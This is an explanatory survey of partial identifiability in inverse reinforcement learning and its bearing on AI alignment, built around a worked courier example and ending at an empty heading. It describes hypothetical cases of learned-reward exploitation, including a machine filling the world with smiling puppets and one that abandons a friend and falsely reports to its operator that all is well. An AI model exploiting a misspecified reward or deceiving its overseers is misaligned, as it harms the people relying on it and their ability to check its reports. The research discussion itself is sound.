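# Whether partial identifiability of rewards is a serious obstacle for AI alignment

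## What behavior leaves undetermined about a reward

Partial identifiability of rewards limits what an observer can learn about an agent's goals by watching the agent act. It matters to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want, because one long-standing proposal is to have machines infer those wants from human behavior instead of having programmers write them down. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction for general readers, uses driving to explain the appeal. A programmer would have to list everything a good driver attends to and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, whereas a machine could learn from recordings of human drivers. Researchers usually express the wants as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and they call inferring this function from behavior *inverse reinforcement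 learning* (IRL).

However, many reward functions fit the same behavior, and more data cannot distinguish between rewards that lead to exactly the same behavior. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for alignment. Their disagreement depends on a few definitions and theorems, which are easiest to follow in a small example.

### A courier at a depot

The usual setting for IRL is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between *states* by choosing *actions*, and the *dynamics* give the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For example, a courier might have three states: the depot, the customer's door and a ditch. At the depot, the courier can take the main road, which always leads to the door, or a muddy shortcut, which leads to the door nine times in ten and to the ditch otherwise. The courier can also stay parked at the depot for one step. From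 the door or the ditch, every action brings the courier back to the depot.

A delivery by the shortcut earns a reward of 10. A delivery by the main road earns 6, because that road has a toll of 4. Every other step earns 0, including the one that ends in the ditch. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Here it is 0.5, which is low for most applications but keeps the arithmetic simple. A reward of 10 two steps away therefore counts as 2.5.

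A *policy* is a rule for which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Suppose the courier always takes the shortcut. The expected reward of one trip is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and the next trip starts two steps later, when rewards count a quarter as much. The policy's value v, starting from the depot, therefore satisfies v = 9 + 0.25v, which gives 12. Always taking the main road gives v = 6 + 0.25v, or 8, and staying parked forever gives 0. The ranking of all policies by value is the *policy order*, and the *regret* of a policy is the best policy's value minus its own. The main road's regret is 12 − 8 = 4. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide regret by the difference in value between the best and worst policies, which gives the main road 4/12, or a third. Without scaling of this kind, the size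 of a regret would depend on the units of the reward.

### Three models of a demonstrator

In the inverse problem, an observer watches the courier, knows the dynamics and the discount factor, and tries to infer the courier's reward. This requires a *behavior model*, an assumption about how the reward of the *demonstrator* (here the courier) leads to behavior. Three such models dominate the literature.

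The simplest is that the demonstrator is optimal and always takes a best action. People make mistakes, so many algorithms assume instead that the demonstrator is *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. Let Q(s, a) stand for the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. The probability of a is then

exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

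where the sum runs over all available actions b, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. At the depot, Q is 12 for the shortcut, 9 for the main road and 6 for staying parked. With β at one third, the courier takes the shortcut about 67 percent of the time, the main road 24 percent, and stays parked 9 percent.

The courier's mistakes help an observer infer the reward. The courier takes the shortcut exp(3β) times as often as the main road, so an observer who knows β can work out that the main road is worse by exactly 3. If the courier never made mistakes, the observer would learn only that the main road is worse.

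In the third model, *maximum causal entropy*, the demonstrator maximizes the discounted sum of reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy) in the choice at each step. The resulting formula looks like the Boltzmann one, except that the Q-values now include the bonuses for randomness in later choices. Skalse and Abate motivate the model with a traveler who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with connections. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone with limited planning ability may prefer the direct train because less can go wrong. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the model is equivalent to the economists' "dynamic discrete choice", in which the agent optimizes perfectly but responds to shocks that the observer cannot see, provided the shocks follow a particular distribution and their scale matches the bonus. Behavior therefore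 cannot distinguish between these two explanations of why people vary their choices.

### All the rewards that make a policy optimal

For an optimal demonstrator, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized every reward function that fits. In the basic case the reward depends only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state. Suppose the demonstrator takes action a₁ in every state. (Relabeling the actions state by state makes this true of any policy that does not randomize.) Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under a₁, Pₐ the table under some other action a, I the identity matrix and γ the discount factor. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

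(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds in every entry. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of values of the states under the demonstrator's policy, and the factor in front of it compares the average value of the next state after a₁ with the average after a. The inequality therefore requires that a₁ never lead, on average, to a worse place than a does. The reward of the current state drops out, since the demonstrator collects it whatever happens next.

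The rewards that satisfy the inequality make up the *feasible reward set*. We leave out the toll here, because a reward on states alone cannot express it. For a cautious courier who always takes the main road, the inequality then sets only two conditions. The door must be worth at least as much as the ditch, from comparing the main road with the shortcut, and at least as much as the depot, from comparing the main road with staying parked. A reward of 5 for the door, 0 for the depot and −1,000 for the ditch meets both conditions, and so does the same reward with the ditch changed to 5.

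The reward that is zero in every state passes too, in this problem and in every other, because multiplying any matrix by a list of zeros gives zeros, and 0 ≥ 0. All policies have the same value under the zero reward, so all of them are optimal, including the observed one. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate, and it is of no practical use. Excluding it helps little. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that any constant reward has the same defect, and a reward that assigns a fixed amount to whatever the demonstrator did and nothing to anything else also fits. Requiring the observed action to be strictly better than its rivals removes the constant rewards, but Komanduru and Honorio note that infinitely many candidates remain, even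 if rewards that differ only in scale are counted as one.

As a heuristic, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the candidate reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. This yields a single answer that a computer can find efficiently, but it gives no reason to think that the demonstrator holds that reward rather than another candidate.

### Changes to a reward that behavior can hide

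An inequality describes the ambiguity that remains under one behavior model. Comparing models is easier if we ask which changes to a reward do not affect the behavior. Four kinds of change account for most of the ambiguity.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It amounts to a change of units.

*Potential shaping* assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward of a step from s to s′ by action a as follows:

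R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Give the depot a potential of 4, the door 12 and the ditch 0. The courier's rewards become:

| Step | Old reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to door by the shortcut | 10 | 6 − 4 | 12 |
| Depot to ditch by the shortcut | 0 | 0 − 4 | −4 |
| Depot to door by the main road | 6 | 6 − 4 | 8 |
| Staying parked at the depot | 0 | 2 − 4 | −2 |
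| Door to depot | 0 | 2 − 12 | −10 |
| Ditch to depot | 0 | 2 − 0 | 2 |

On the main road the courier now earns 8 on the way out and −10 on the way back, which counts as −5. A round trip brings 3, so v = 3 + 0.25v and v = 4. The outward leg of the shortcut brings 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 4 = 10.4 on average. Its return leg brings 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 2 = −8.8, which counts as −4.4. The round trip therefore brings 6, and v = 8. Staying parked gives v = −2 + 0.5v, so v = −4. The totals have fallen from 12 to 8 for the shortcut, from 8 to 4 for the main road, and from 0 to −4 for staying parked. Every policy loses exactly 4, the potential of the depot, because the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only the starting state's potential remains on any path. Yet a reader who took the new rewards as a description of the courier's preferences would conclude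 that the courier hates leaving customers.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced shaping as a way to speed up learning and showed that, like positive scaling, it preserves optimal policies. They also showed that any other change to the reward may lead to worse policies unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

*Successor redistribution* relies on such a further assumption, that the dynamics stay fixed. It moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, it can raise the reward for a delivery by the shortcut from 10 to 20 and lower the reward for landing in the ditch from 0 to −90. The expected reward of the shortcut is still 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 90 = 9, so a courier who is indifferent to the ditch drives the same way as one who strongly wants to avoid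 it. If a step has probability zero, its reward can be any number. This applies to ending up in the ditch by the main road, which never happens.

Much of the literature defines the reward on states and actions alone, without the outcome, which formally eliminates redistribution. Skalse and Abate accept that this loses nothing within a single environment. But a reward defined this way is an average over outcomes, and the average is correct only for the dynamics used to compute it.

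The widest class consists of *optimality-preserving transformations*, which include all the changes so far. Such a transformation assigns an arbitrary new value ψ(s) to each state, then sets new rewards so that the expected reward of an action plus γ times the expected ψ of the next state equals ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before and is less than ψ(s) for every other action. The optimal actions stay optimal, but the others can become arbitrarily bad. In the courier example, one such transformation keeps the values as they are and lowers the reward for the main road from 6 to −100. The shortcut is still the best choice, but the main road, which used to be second best, is now far worse than staying parked.

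### What each behavior model leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) shows exactly which of these changes an observer with unlimited data could not detect under each behavior model.

| Behavior model | Potential shaping | Successor redistribution | Positive scaling | Other optimality-preserving changes |
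|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Boltzmann-rational | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Maximum causal entropy | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |

The courier example explains the rows. All three models derive behavior from Q-values, which depend only on expected rewards, so redistribution changes behavior under none of them. Shaping lowers every Q-value at the depot by 4, which leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between Q-values. Doubling all rewards doubles those differences, and the shortcut's share rises from 67 to 87 percent. The observer can detect this change only by knowing β beforehand, since a courier with doubled rewards and half the β would behave identically to the original. The theorems take β, which sets the level of noise, as given.

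Cao and colleagues count how many numbers in the reward stay undetermined in the entropy model. With three states and three actions, a reward on states and actions consists of nine numbers. The observed action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so each state gives two independent constraints, six in all. Three numbers stay free, one for each state, and these correspond to the potentials. The observer can pick any value for each state and find exactly one reward that has those values and yields the observed policy. If the reward may also depend on the outcome of the action, it consists of 27 numbers, and there are still only six constraints.

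An observer can remove some of the ambiguity by assumption. Kang describes economists' practice of setting the reward of one "anchor" action in each state to zero, which fixes the potentials and so fully determines the reward on states and actions. The analyst chooses these values without support from the data. Observing behavior in a second environment is more informative. Cao and colleagues prove that if the same reward guides entropy-regularized behavior under two sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, the observer can recover it up to an added constant.

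The row for the optimal demonstrator slightly overstates how much behavior reveals under that model, because it assumes that a demonstrator with several equally good actions takes each of them at least some of the time. If the courier always picks the same one out of habit, the observer cannot tell a tie from a preference. Skalse and Abate show that the data then do not determine even the full set of optimal policies.

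Policies also can't be observed directly. The data are *trajectories*, records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took in them. Under the two noisy models, every action has some chance of occurring, so every state the courier could reach eventually appears in the data. An optimal courier who keeps to the main road never enters the ditch, so the data impose only the weak condition that the ditch is not attractive enough to draw the courier in.

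### Comparing a source with a use

This ambiguity is not necessarily a problem. Someone who only wants to know the courier's best route doesn't need to know whether the ditch is worth 0 or −90. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues turned this idea into a test of whether the ambiguity matters for a given use of the reward, and the dispute over reward ambiguity is largely about the result of that test.

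A learner with unlimited data will find a reward function that produces the same data as the true one, but if several do, the data do not determine which of them it finds. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use of the learned reward when any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result. In symbols, if f(R) is the data that a reward R produces and g(R) is the result of using it, then f(R₁) = f(R₂) must imply g(R₁) = g(R₂).

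For the Boltzmann-rational courier, the original reward, the shaped reward from the table above, and the redistributed reward with its ditch at −90 belong to the same group. All three give the shortcut as the best route from this depot, so the ambiguity doesn't matter if the reward is used only to find that route. It also doesn't matter for ranking every policy, whether for this courier or for any other Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Skalse and Abate prove that, for given dynamics and a given discount factor, two rewards order policies the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Those changes cover everything that a noisy demonstrator's behavior leaves undetermined. The ambiguity does matter if the reward is used to say how bad the ditch is, because the group contains both 0 and −90 as answers.

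For the optimal courier, finding the best route also passes the test, almost trivially, but ranking the alternatives fails it. One group now contains both a reward that makes the main road worth 6 and a reward that makes it worth −100, so the observer cannot tell whether the courier would rather pay the toll or stay parked. Skalse and Abate show that some failure of this kind exists in every environment except those with only one state and two actions.

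If two rewards produce the same data, any computation on that data gives the same result for both. The result is therefore at least as ambiguous about the reward as the data, however good the algorithm. Combining two data sources can help if each distinguishes some rewards that the other does not.

The test assumes that someone has specified the use, including its environment, and that the behavior model is true of the demonstrator. For alignment, the questions are therefore whether the uses people have in mind for a learned reward tolerate the ambiguity that human behavior leaves, and whether that ambiguity is the right thing to worry about. There are four views, and they do not divide neatly by author; Joar Skalse, for example, has proved results that support more than one. The first is that the ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine acts in the setting where it learned the reward.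 The second is that deployment always changes the setting, as a week of rain would change the odds on the shortcut, so assurances about the original setting do not carry over. The third is that a machine needs to know only the part of the reward that affects which decision is best, and that complete identification was never a sensible goal. The fourth is that the larger difficulty lies in the behavior model, because people are neither optimal nor Boltzmann-rational, and an observer who misreads how they act may settle on a reward outside the true group.

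## How an estimation problem became an argument about alignment

Researchers dealt with reward ambiguity for years before writers on AI safety based an argument on it. Cao and colleagues note that when the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, he already saw that even perfect information about optimal behavior would not uniquely determine the reward. Economists had found the same problem independently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields by Rawat and Rust (2026), cites results by Hotz and Miller from 1993 and by Rust himself from 1994. How much the ambiguity concerned researchers depended on what they wanted to use the reward for.

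### Bees and apprentices

One of Ng and Russell's two purposes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* was to find out what a natural system is optimizing. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. A biologist might ask how much nectar a bee will give up to avoid a longer flight. If two answers fit everything the bee does, they also predict the same flights in the same meadow, and the biologist can keep the simpler one. She may then be wrong about the bee's goals, which is a scientific error, but nobody is going to build a machine to pursue those goals more effectively than the bee does.

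The other purpose was to train an apprentice, a machine that acquires an expert's skill. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that an apprentice can come close to the expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for the courier might be deliveries, tolls and landings in the ditch. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its *feature counts*, the expected number of times each feature occurs, with later occurrences discounted.

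The courier who always takes the shortcut has a count of 1.2 for deliveries, about 0.13 for ditches and 0 for tolls. If a delivery is worth 10 and the ditch 0, the policy's value is 12. If a delivery is worth 20 and the ditch −90, the value is still 12 (24 − 12). An apprentice that reproduces the counts earns what the courier earns, whichever weights the courier really has. But it can't work out from the counts alone how to do better.

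An IRL algorithm still has to output some reward function, and Ng and Russell chose one by margin and simplicity. For each state, they calculate how much better the next state is on average after the observed action than after the best alternative. They add up these margins, subtract a penalty λ times the total size of all the rewards, and pick the reward function with the highest score. The analyst also caps the size of each reward, because otherwise doubling all the rewards would double the score.

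The cautious courier, who always takes the main road, shows what this rule contributes. Suppose rewards are limited to between −10 and 10, and let door, ditch and depot stand for the rewards of those states. The main road's margin is 0.1 × (door − ditch) over the shortcut and ⅔ × (door − depot) over staying parked. If λ is positive but below 0.1, the rule selects 10 for the door, 0 for the depot and −10 for the ditch. If λ is above 0.1, it selects zero for every state. The courier's driving implies only that the door is at least as good as the ditch and the depot, so the −10 comes from the analyst's limit and the 0 from the penalty.

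Rawat and Rust report Ramachandran and Amir's (2007) finding that the margin rule selects the most probable reward for someone who believed, before seeing any data, that most rewards are zero. This hidden assumption is sensible for a robot with one goal to reach, but odd for human values if these have as many parts as most writers on alignment think.

One hope in the early work depended on more than a good fit to the expert's behavior. Arora and Doshi (2018) report in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Russell had argued that rewards transfer to new situations better than policies do. Similarly, when a road closes, a driver who knows the destination can find another route more easily than one who has only memorized the turns. But a learned reward has this advantage only if it is also correct for situations and actions not seen in the expert's behavior.

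Economists depend on this kind of transfer. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who estimated Danish car owners' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and used the estimate to predict what the owners would do under lower taxes. Rawat and Rust call the economists' anchor actions "far from innocuous" because a model with the wrong anchor can fit past behavior perfectly and still make false predictions about behavior under new conditions.

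### Doing better than the demonstrator

Alignment researchers wanted to use IRL for more than teaching machines to perform demonstrated tasks. In a post on the modeling assumptions behind IRL, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans name Russell as the best-known proponent of using it to learn human values. That project would eventually involve machines much more powerful than the people they learn from. Such a machine would pursue the learned values in ways that no person had demonstrated, so an error in the learned reward could matter even if that reward fit the demonstrations as well as the true one.

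*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of this worry. Its main example uses labeled outcomes instead of demonstrations. Suppose programmers show a machine many real cases of happy people and suffering people, and rate the happy cases high and the suffering cases low. In nearly all of these cases, whatever looks like a happy human is a human, about two meters tall and with moral worth. The ratings therefore fit a reward for human happiness, but they also fit a reward for human-shaped objects that display happiness. A machine that maximizes the number of such objects will fill the world with smiling puppets, which it will make small and easy to produce so that it can make more of them.

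Soares supports the general point with Russell's 2014 remark that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compares this to linear programming, where an optimal solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. He also cites Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit that oscillates. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

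The "often" in Russell's remark is important because an optimizer has a reason to push a neglected variable only if doing so helps with something the objective counts, as making the puppets smaller helps with making more of them. The radio circuit is good evidence that a search can exploit features its designers overlooked, but weaker evidence that people will care about those features.

Soares's ambiguity also differs from the one in the theorems because it comes from gaps in the training data. A few examples of smiling puppets, labeled with low ratings, would show the machine that puppets don't count, whereas no amount of data on the courier's driving would determine the potentials. Soares did not expect testing to catch these gaps, since people who overlook a dimension when they collect the data will probably overlook it again when they design the tests. He proposed research on *ambiguity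 identification*, in which the machine notices the dimensions on which its data provide little information and asks its operators about them. He expected this to be hard, because a machine might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asked whether brains are necessary. A later agenda, Taylor (2016), listed this problem first among eight research topics.

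Soares objected that existing versions of IRL describe preferences in terms of observations. He imagined an operator who asks a machine to hide a friend from danger. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend, report that all is well and use what it saves to improve the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what they observe in the second case, though the facts would horrify them.

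In 2018 Rohin Shah edited *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum. Its first part is about whether a machine could learn human values from behavior even in principle. In his introduction, *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah defines the project as learning an explicit utility function (a rule that can score entire histories) from human behavior, so that a machine maximizing it can outperform humans. He assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data. It can even place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what they do.

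These concessions remove most of the ambiguity that worried Ng and Russell, because an observer who can change the environment at will can distinguish many rewards that agree in any single environment. Shah also sets aside distribution shift, which he lists among the practical problems. The remaining difficulty is telling a person's goals from their mistakes. Christiano argued in the sequence that a machine needs a model of human error to know how to improve on human decisions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) wrote that this ambiguity, unlike the one that worried Ng and Russell, matters in practice and persists no matter how many environments the person is observed in.

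Shah used the ambiguity to argue against ambitious value learning as a research goal. In the discussion below his post, he called it hard and probably the wrong target, and the sequence later covers whether there was ever a good case for giving a machine a utility function. But he allowed that a machine with a wrong model of human mistakes might still infer a utility function close enough to the right one to bring about a great future.

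Russell drew a more hopeful lesson in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them. He calls this uncertainty crucial in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and argues in a later essay that it makes machines more controllable and more deferential. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already described such a machine as a player in a game that shares the human's reward but doesn't know at first what it is. On this account, the danger comes from a machine that is certain of the wrong objective, since a machine that knows its objective is ambiguous has a reason to ask.

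### The argument in premises

People often argue that learning from behavior is unsafe because behavior underdetermines reward and a strong optimizer exploits whatever is undetermined. That conclusion requires more than these two premises.

1. Human behavior, in any quantity, fits many reward functions, and the true one is among them.
2. In the setting where the machine acts, some of the other rewards recommend actions that are very bad by the true one.
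3. A strong optimizer that has adopted one of these rewards will find such actions and take them.
4. The machine can neither rule these rewards out nor act safely while they remain possible.
5. Therefore, a strong optimizer that learns its reward from human behavior is unsafe.

The short version leaves out premises 2 and 4, and much of the disagreement is about them.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Rawat and Rust mention a reward that anyone can write down without solving a problem, by giving each action the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator takes it. Under the maximum causal entropy model, with the weight on randomness set to one, this reward fits the behavior perfectly. It differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, averaged over outcomes, even though it seems merely to restate the data. A machine that maximizes it in the original setting, with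 no bonus for randomness, will therefore choose a policy that is optimal by the true reward, and may well do better than the demonstrator. Those who hold that ambiguity is harmless in the setting where the reward was learned reject premise 2 on grounds like these, and a stronger optimizer does not weaken their reply.

Those who hold that deployment always changes the setting accept all the premises. They defend premise 2 by arguing that the machine will not act in the original setting. Suppose a machine has watched the cautious courier and adopted a reward of 5 for the door, 5 for the ditch and 0 for the depot, which fits the courier's behavior. As long as the machine can do only what the courier could, the main road remains a best choice. But suppose it finds that it can stay in the ditch instead of returning to the depot. It would then earn 5 at every step, while deliveries earn 5 every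 second step. Its best plan is to keep taking the muddy shortcut until it slides into the ditch, and then stay there. Starting from the depot, this plan is worth about 3.5, compared with 3.3 for the main road. The dynamics of the old roads are the same, but the machine has an option that the courier lacked.

One objection to premise 4 is that a machine needs to know only the part of the reward that affects its decision. It doesn't have to find the true reward if it can rule out the candidates that would change that decision. For the machine just described, one question about the ditch would be enough. Russell also rejects premise 4, but he argues that a machine can act safely before it has ruled out those candidates.

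Those who think the model of human behavior is the real difficulty deny the last clause of premise 1. The true reward is sure to be among those that fit only if people turn rewards into behavior in the way the learner assumes. This objection doesn't make the conclusion less worrying, because if the behavior model is wrong, more data may lead the learner to exclude the true reward with growing confidence.

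None of the four views is mainly about premise 3, although Soares gives it the most space. Shah's remark about a near miss is a reason to doubt premise 3, at least when the learned reward is close to the true one. How close the two must be presumably depends on how hard the machine optimizes.

### Comparisons and written principles

By 2026, developers learn most rewards for AI systems from comparisons and written principles instead of demonstrations. People, or models that apply the principles, judge which of two answers is better, and the developers fit a reward R to the judgments. The usual behavior model gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

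exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the model is right and the judges compare every pair of answers to a question, their comparisons determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which answer is best. In this respect, comparisons are far more informative than demonstrations.

In practice, though, judges see a tiny share of the possible answers. The reward that developers fit also scores all the others, and a strong optimizer may search among those. The argument that still applies is therefore closer to Soares's version, which was about labeled outcomes from the start, than to the one that descends from Ng and Russell. Written principles help with cases that no judge has seen, but a principle can be read in several ways, just as several rewards can fit the same set of comparisons.

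Work on demonstrations has meanwhile clarified when ambiguity does harm. Rawat and Rust explain that rewards that fit the same behavior can lead to different behavior when the dynamics change. They also cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that some predictions about changed settings are the same under every reward that fits the observed behavior. The applications are less alarming than one might expect from the argument in premises. Wang and colleagues (2025), whom Rawat and Rust quote, report "great success" in guiding self-driving cars through unfamiliar environments with rewards learned from expert drivers.

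Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, in what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. It recommends routes on much the same roads that the travelers had used, and a bad recommendation typically delays someone by a few minutes.

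## The view that ambiguity is harmless where the reward was learned

The argument in premises depends on there being a reward that fits the demonstrator's behavior but recommends very bad actions where the machine acts. No such reward exists if the machine acts in the environment where it learned the reward and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or maximizes causal entropy. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with unlimited data and the right behavior model ends up with a reward that ranks every policy in that environment exactly as the true reward does. They conclude that "the ambiguity of these models is unproblematic" and call the result good news, though they attach conditions.

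A complete ranking protects against more than choosing the wrong policy as best. The learned reward gives every policy its true value plus the same constant. Any change of policy that raises the learned total therefore raises the true total by the same amount, so a powerful optimizer has nothing to exploit. A weak optimizer is also safe, because if training stops nine tenths of the way from the worst policy to the best by the learned reward, it has also come nine tenths of the way by the true reward.

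Skalse and Abate also define a distance between rewards, from 0 to 1. To compute it, they remove whatever shaping and redistribution can change, put both rewards on the same scale, and compare what is left. The distance bounds the regret a machine can incur by optimizing one reward in place of the other. The distance is 0 between the true reward and any reward the learner might find.

### From frequencies to a ranking

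The courier shows why this works. An observer who knows the roads, the discount factor of 0.5 and the courier's β can turn the frequencies of any two actions into a difference in value:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/β) ln(p(a) / p(b)).

At the depot, taking the shortcut is worth 3 more than taking the main road, which is worth 3 more than staying parked. At the door and in the ditch, every action leads back to the depot and the courier chooses evenly among them, so the actions at each place have equal value.

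The observer can't tell from the frequencies how much it is worth to be at the depot. Suppose the observer gives the best action in every state a value of 0. The main road then has a value of −3 and staying parked −6. An action's value is its expected reward plus half the value of the next state, and every state now has value 0, so these numbers are also the rewards. The learned reward penalizes using the main road by 3 and staying parked by 6, and it gives nothing for deliveries.

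This reward looks nothing like the courier's own, but it ranks policies correctly. Always taking the shortcut is worth 0, always taking the main road is worth −4 (since v = −3 + 0.25v), and staying parked forever is worth −12. The true values are 12, 8 and 0, so each policy's value is exactly 12 lower under this reward. If the observer had chosen other values for the states, the difference would have been a different constant.

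For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the observer must also subtract the bonuses for randomness. These bonuses depend only on the action probabilities, which the observer already knows. Economists were the first to show that only the potentials remain undetermined. Magnac and Thesmar proved it in 2002, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recounts.

### What mistakes reveal

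A demonstrator's mistakes reveal how much is at stake, as well as which action is better. Suppose two couriers, both with a β of one third, each choose between two roads a thousand times. The first takes the better road 731 times and the worse one 269 times. The logarithm of 731/269 is 1, so the difference in reward between the roads is 3. The second courier's counts are 953 and 47, so the difference is about 9. If neither courier made mistakes, both would take the better road every time, and nobody could tell from their records which had more at stake.

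The mistakes are informative only because worse mistakes are rarer. Suppose a third courier picks a road at random on one trip in ten and otherwise takes the better one. This courier's counts will be about 950 and 50 whether the better road is worth 1 more or 100 more. An observer who wrongly applied the Boltzmann formula would identify the better road correctly but would calculate that it is worth 8.8 more in both cases.

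Systematic errors can be informative too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, altered the equation a perfect planner uses to value actions, producing many kinds of irrational behavior. They found that an irrational person whom a robot models correctly can convey more about the reward than a perfectly rational person. Their explanation is that irrationality can strengthen the statistical dependence between reward and behavior, so that an irrational planner acts differently under rewards for which a perfect planner would act identically. They found the same in a driving task with shortsighted demonstrators.

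### When the demonstrator makes no mistakes

An optimal demonstrator still shows the machine a best policy, but the ranking of the other policies is mostly lost.

In a canteen with three dishes, which is about the smallest case, a diner who always picks the soup has not revealed whether the stew is better than the pie. If the diner alternates between soup and stew, the pie must come last, and the ranking is complete. Skalse and Abate regard such lucky cases as marginal. In larger environments, even an observer who knows the right action in each of two states can't tell in which state a mistake would be worse. Skalse and Abate do not calculate how far apart two rewards that fit the same optimal behavior can be on their scale, but they expect the distance to usually be large.

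This matters when the best policy becomes unavailable. Suppose the city closes the muddy shortcut. One reward that fits an optimal courier's behavior gives −100 for a trip by the main road, so a machine with that reward would stay parked forever. The reward learned from the noisy courier already ranks policies that never use the shortcut. It puts always taking the main road (−4) above staying parked (−12), so a machine with that reward would take the main road.

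The missing ranking also matters when the optimizer is imperfect. A machine might fail to master the muddy road and settle for the best policy it can manage. Under the reward with the −100, that policy is to stay parked, which is worth 0, compared with about −133 for the main road. Under the courier's own reward, no policy is worse than staying parked.

One remedy is to add an example of bad behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes choosing, from the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the one under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the widest margin. A random policy can serve as the baseline if there is no natural one. This excludes rewards under which the demonstrators and the baseline do equally well, but several rewards may still tie for the widest margin.

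### Matching the demonstrator without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng offer a different kind of assurance, which needs no model of mistakes at all. Write μ for a policy's list of feature counts and w for the demonstrator's unknown weights, so that the policy's value is w · μ. The apprentice's value then differs from the demonstrator's by

|w · (μ_apprentice − μ_demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_apprentice − μ_demonstrator‖,

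where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, regarded as a vector. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that ‖w‖ is at most 1. If the two lists of counts are within ε of each other, the two values are also within ε, for every set of weights the demonstrator could have.

Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and looks for new weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy so far. It stops when the margin falls below ε. The weights in each round are formally a guess at the reward, but the algorithm uses them to find a remaining difference in the counts. At the end, a person can pick one of the policies, or the apprentice can draw one at random at the start of each run, with odds that bring the average counts close to the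 demonstrator's.

Abbeel and Ng also give an upper bound on the data required. With three features, a discount factor of 0.5, a tolerated error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, their formula gives about 11,500 recorded trips. In practice, far less can be enough. One of them drove on a simulated highway for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm's driving looked like the demonstration in every style.

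The fifth style shows that an apprentice can closely match a driver's behaviour even when the learned weights are wrong. The driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, neither seeking nor avoiding collisions. The apprentice's collision count was 0.054, close to the driver's 0.060, yet the weights behind its policy gave collisions a small positive reward. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. The false weight did no harm on that highway because staying in the middle lane mattered far more.

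This guarantee is weaker than Skalse and Abate's because it covers only matching the demonstrator, bad habits included, and doesn't rank other policies. It is stronger in that the demonstrator need not be optimal, or noisy in any particular way. It does require a good list of features. If part of the true reward depends on something missing from the list, the apprentice may fall short of the demonstrator by an amount proportional to the largest value that part can take.

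### How much the conditions demand

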